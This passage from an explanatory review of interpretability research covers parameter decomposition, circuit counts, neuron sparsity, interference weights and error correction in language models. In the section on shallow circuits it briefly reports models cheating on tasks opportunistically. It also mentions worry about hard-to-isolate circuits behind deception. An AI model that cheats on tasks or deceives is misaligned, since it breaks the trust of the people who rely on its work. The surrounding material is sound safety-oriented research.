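- The weights should split into simple pieces that add up to the original matrices. Only a few pieces should matter on any input, and removing any of the others should make little difference. In the stronger version, a layer has more pieces than neurons.
- Each mechanism should use a small share of a layer's neurons, which limits the noise it lets in.
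- The model should suppress small disturbances to its activations, except along the directions of its own features, where a disturbance could be a real signal.

### Splitting weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition tests the prediction about weights. If training writes mechanisms into the weights, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) puts the reasoning, then the weights are a natural place to look for them. The first version of the method used components that each spanned the whole network, so every component took as much memory as another copy of the model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method cheaper by writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

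*W* ≈ *u₁v₁*ᵀ + *u₂v₂*ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the layer's input points along one direction, *v*, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, *u*, to the output. In the 2025 construction, a circuit with *d* neurons adds a matrix of rank at most *d* to each layer's weights, so it would appear as up to *d* pieces per layer. Standard matrix factorisations never need more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, but parameter decomposition allows more because the circuits may be in superposition.

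There are endless ways to split a matrix, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. A second network looks at the model's activations and gives every piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. The method then multiplies the piece by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can have any strength from full to none. The model's output should stay nearly the same whatever the values of *r*.

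Nobody can test every combination, so the 2025 version drew *r* at random. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) also search for the combination that does the most damage. Their training objective has five terms. Two measure the change in the model's output, one under random removals and the other under the most damaging removals found. The other three penalise the number of important pieces, pieces that are important on many tokens, and any part of the weights that the pieces leave out.

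Someone could invent a separate component for every training input, each reproducing the model's output on that input alone, and switch on only the matching one. The output would be perfect, but the components would not explain how the model works. Requiring that unimportant components be removable in any combination rules this out, because components made for other inputs may then be left on, and they would ruin the output.

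The penalty on frequent use discourages a decomposition from counting several circuits as one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of an error-free ping-pong network that stores 64 one-neuron circuits in layers of 21 neurons, only eight of which carry the circuits' own signals. The eight circuits that start from the same neuron all lie in one column of the weight matrix, and a column is a single rank-one piece. Without the penalty, a decomposition could therefore report eight pieces instead of 64. Each time a piece is used, the penalty adds roughly the base-2 logarithm of the piece's total number of uses. Splitting a piece into eight that are each used an eighth as often lowers the penalty by three units per use. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best measure of simplicity, so any count of pieces depends partly on their choice.

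### How many pieces a small language model has

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They started with 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 weight matrices, and 9,972 remained in use. On average, a token needed 205 of these, or about 2%.

| Layer | Pieces in use | Pieces needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 45 |
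| Second | 848 | 19 |
| Third | 1,943 | 50 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92 |

Many of the pieces have recognisable functions. One in the second layer responds to forms of the verb "to be" and interacts with another that responds to "it", which helps the model detect phrases such as "it is". Shi and colleagues caution that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. That concern is weaker here, because the importance scores come from testing which pieces the model can do without.

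In December 2025, Bushnaq reported that layers rarely had more rank-one pieces than neurons in very early results from decomposing models such as GPT-2 Small. The later counts, from a different model, mostly agree. Each layer of that model has 3,072 MLP neurons. The first and fourth layers have more pieces than that, but their totals cover six matrices, and a single matrix would need more than 80% of its layer's pieces to exceed 3,072. In the second layer, the four attention matrices have 386 pieces and the two MLP matrices have 462, or about one for every seven neurons.

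The number of pieces in use also doesn't seem to depend on how many are available. In four runs, Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method between half and four times the original number, and 6,500 to 7,000 stayed in use each time. By contrast, transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer with a wider and sparser one, used nearly all the extra units they were given.

These results support the weaker version of the hypothesis but provide little evidence for the stronger one. However, the count may be too low. The model's prediction loss was 2.72 with every piece switched on, close to the original 2.71, but rose to 2.94 with only the pieces judged important. The original model had reached that level after about 12% of its training. Much of what a model learns later in training is probably rare knowledge, where one would expect many seldom-used circuits.

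The supposedly unimportant pieces also affect the output more than they should. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of them, the divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, so some combinations change the output completely. The decomposition may be wrong in places, but even a correct decomposition of a packed network could fail this test. For example, if 10,000 idle circuits each contribute noise of 0.001, the noise mostly cancels to about 0.1, but an adversary who removed every circuit with a negative contribution would leave about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a similar toy case and conclude that requiring complete robustness would be too strict.

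The number of pieces isn't enough to tell how close the model is to the theoretical ceiling of about one circuit per weight, because a piece is much larger than a weight. Each piece has two directions, which take 1,536 numbers to specify in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix. The 9,972 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with the 28 million weights they came from. If all the directions were unrelated, the model would be near its capacity. Pieces that read or write the same features share directions, which lowers the total, but it's unclear by how much. Bushnaq expected much wider models to have more circuits per neuron, and this model is too small to test that.

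Some mechanisms aren't sparse. Two pieces in the second layer together direct attention to recent tokens, and one matters on about 97% of tokens and the other on nearly 100%. A commenter on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubted that transformers are very sparse, and worried that the circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind deception, might also be active on many tokens. The reply was that circuits are much easier to separate when they aren't in use nearly all the time, although the method may not yet be able to separate very common ones.

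### Facts that share an answer

Language models have memorised a vast number of facts. If each fact needed its own circuit, a model would need far more circuits than these counts suggest, and the rotation test showed how hard it is to fit in even twice as many as dedicated packing allows. Linsefors and Bushnaq suspect that most facts don't need their own circuit. For example, "Paris" is the answer both to where the Eiffel Tower is and to what the capital of France is. The same neurons could handle both facts, along with every other prompt that "Paris" completes.

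Circuits that produce the same answer can share neurons without harm. If a prompt asking where the Eiffel Tower is partly activates the neurons for the capital of France, that only adds support for the correct answer, Paris. A thousand facts with 50 possible answers might therefore need 50 groups of neurons, one for each answer. A prompt could still activate the group for a wrong answer.

Linsefors and Bushnaq also suspect that many memorisation circuits are shallow, so noise has fewer layers to build up in. By the average-error formula, a network can hold four times as many two-layer circuits as five-layer ones. They expect that a model like GPT-2 may not have many more independent circuits than neurons, but stress that this is speculation based on early work.

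Sharing circuits reduces the number needed, but the facts still take up weights, as they did in the *Challenge* networks. A model could therefore run short of weights for storing facts even with a modest number of circuits.

### The case for many shallow circuits

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a post from March 2026, argues for a much larger number of circuits, one that grows faster than the network's width. It compares a language model to a lookup table whose entries are circuits that take few steps, correct errors and can pass results to one another. The post's "extremely speculative" guess is that a trillion-parameter model has fewer than a quadrillion of them.

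The argument starts from how language models behaved in early 2026. They were capable, but often seemed to try one strategy after another, making little use of the details of a failed attempt to plan the next. When they cheated on a task, the cheating looked opportunistic rather than part of a longer plan. To explain this, the post suggests that a model might quickly select a suitable circuit from a huge collection, using features of the problem that it can compute in parallel. Other explanations are possible, including habits from training, and the post has no measurements of weights that could distinguish between them.

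A model with a trillion weights couldn't hold a quadrillion unrelated circuits, even if each circuit had only one weight. But the post's author explained in the comments that "circuit" mostly meant a whole forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Different forward passes can reuse the same mechanisms. If a model had 100 mechanisms in each of eight layers and used one from each layer, those 800 mechanisms would provide ten quadrillion possible routes. The post's guess is therefore compatible with a model that has thousands or millions of mechanisms.

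A footnote discusses whether polynomial growth, which Hänni and colleagues had proved for logic gates, would be enough. It says such growth makes the picture more feasible but less likely, because a polynomial number of circuits might be too few to handle the world's complexity. Sharing parts between circuits weakens this objection too, because the number of routes through the parts can grow much faster than the number of parts.

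Several replies accepted the general picture but questioned its details. One commenter thought that models contain some deeper, more general mechanisms alongside an enormous number of shallow ones. The author thought that shallow circuits could still generalise, and cited a known circuit for modular arithmetic that fits in a one-layer transformer. Another commenter noted that the residual stream already makes circuits easy to combine. A third argued that gradient descent should favour narrow circuits because it adjusts weights to improve performance on individual examples, whereas evolution selects for whatever helps over a lifetime.

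The strongest disagreement was about safety. The post suggests that thorough training could check and correct nearly all the circuits, so alignment would depend mainly on how much computing power developers use for it. A commenter objected that shallow circuits, like logic gates, can combine into almost any program, so checking every circuit would not show what the combinations do.

### How many neurons each mechanism uses

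About 20% of GPT-2's MLP neurons are active at once, far more than the few per cent in the hand-built networks. But the 20% includes the neurons used by all the active circuits together, while the prediction is about each circuit separately. If every circuit used a random 1% of a layer, 22 active circuits would activate about 20% of it.

The high activity rate limits the simplest way of blocking noise, which is to keep idle neurons switched off. In the 2025 construction, noise passing between idle circuits dies out only if the fraction of open neurons, multiplied by Td/D (the ratio of circuit neurons to neurons in the layer), is less than one. If 20% are open, the circuits must have fewer than five times as many neurons as the layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq's noise-blocking pairs of neurons could get around this limit, because they work even when both neurons are active. The 20% figure is therefore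 compatible with the stronger hypothesis, but it isn't evidence that GPT-2 contains such pairs, because a model with fewer circuits than neurons could have the same activity rate.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how many neurons a task needs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 460,000 MLP neurons, unfinished sentences such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". They scored each neuron's contribution to the preference for the correct verb, kept the highest-scoring neurons and fixed the rest at their average values. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly.

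Earlier studies had found neurons a poor basis for such circuits, but they had usually measured the output of the whole MLP layer, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Measuring the neurons themselves gave circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better scoring method closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features. Arora and colleagues also traced a two-step task in which the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the state, and changing their activity changed the model's answer.

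This supports the prediction that each mechanism uses few neurons, but dedicated neurons would produce the same result. The experiment didn't test whether the same neurons also serve unrelated tasks, as superposition would require. The circuits are probably also incomplete, because fixing the other neurons at their averages preserves whatever they contribute to all the test sentences, which followed only four templates. The 200 neurons are mainly those that distinguish singular from plural, and the model may need many others to process the sentence.

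### Noise in the weights

If features share dimensions, the connections between them should contain noise. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) looked for this noise in a small network that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recovered them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself. Because the directions overlap, the trained network also had many connections between unrelated features, which they call interference weights. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful connections were positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

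An earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model had found similar patterns in the connections from features to output tokens. For some features, the useful and useless connections overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones could not separate them. Olah and colleagues needed a more complicated toy network to reproduce this overlap, one that computed new values from 128 features in 16 dimensions.

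The resemblance suggests that real weights contain noise from superposition, but it is weak evidence about the number of circuits. The simpler toy network only stores and recovers its features, so a model that stored many features and computed little with them would show the same noise. The features in the language model were also estimates, and an estimate that blends two real features would have stray connections too. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

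Olah and colleagues also question whether a shared network's weights are a sum of its circuits' weights. Suppose two features point in opposite directions along a single dimension, and a circuit for each has to double its feature. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each circuit added its own weight of 2, as in the constructions, the total would be 4 and both results would be twice as large as they should be. They suspect that shared weights sometimes behave more like a maximum than a sum. Parameter decomposition would then find one piece where there are two circuits, which is another way it could undercount them.

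Real models also spread interference less evenly than the theory assumes. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* examined 40 published matrices of feature directions and found interference between 0.6% and 20% above the theoretical minimum. Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model came within 0.7%, so the excess reflects something the model learned. For example, related features may share directions. The error formulas for packed circuits assume that circuits are unrelated, so they may be too optimistic for real models.

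### Which disturbances a model ignores

Theory predicts that a network computing in superposition has to correct errors, and that the correction must treat feature directions differently from other directions. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, from July 2026, tested this by disturbing the residual stream early in a model and measuring the effect near the end. Disturbances below a threshold size had almost no effect. The paper measured this threshold for two directions separately, then for mixtures of the two.

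Let *a* and *b* be the parts of a disturbance along the two directions, each divided by the size that reaches the breaking point alone. The breaking points of the mixtures closely followed a curve of the form

*a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ = 1.

If *p* is 2, the curve is part of a circle, so only the total size of the disturbance matters. If *p* is larger, a mixture has to be larger than either pure direction to have the same effect, so the model is especially sensitive to the pure directions. Error correction in superposition requires a model to single out more directions than it has dimensions, which a model with *p* equal to 2 couldn't do.

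The researchers compared several kinds of direction in Gemma-2-9B. Their main candidates for real features were contrasts between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The last column gives the extra size an equal mixture needs, calculated from *p*.

| Directions | Average *p* | Extra size for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasts between matched prompts | 2.42 | 6.2% |
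| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 4.3% |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 3.3% |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 0.8% |
| Main axes of variation in the activations | 2.03 | 0.5% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 0.5% |

The effect is small but consistent. For the matched prompts, the average *p* stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and many variations of the method. It fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the candidate features. It also fell this way in a toy network with known features, so the true *p* for a language model's features may be higher than these estimates.

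The researchers acknowledge that training could have made the models robust in some more general way than by correcting errors from superposition, for instance by pulling unusual activations back towards their normal range. A high *p* also doesn't reliably identify features. When the researchers searched for directions that maximised it, they found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. Even if the models do correct errors feature by feature, that doesn't show how many circuits they contain. A model with fewer circuits than neurons could still store its features in overlapping directions, and would then benefit from suppressing noise in the same way.
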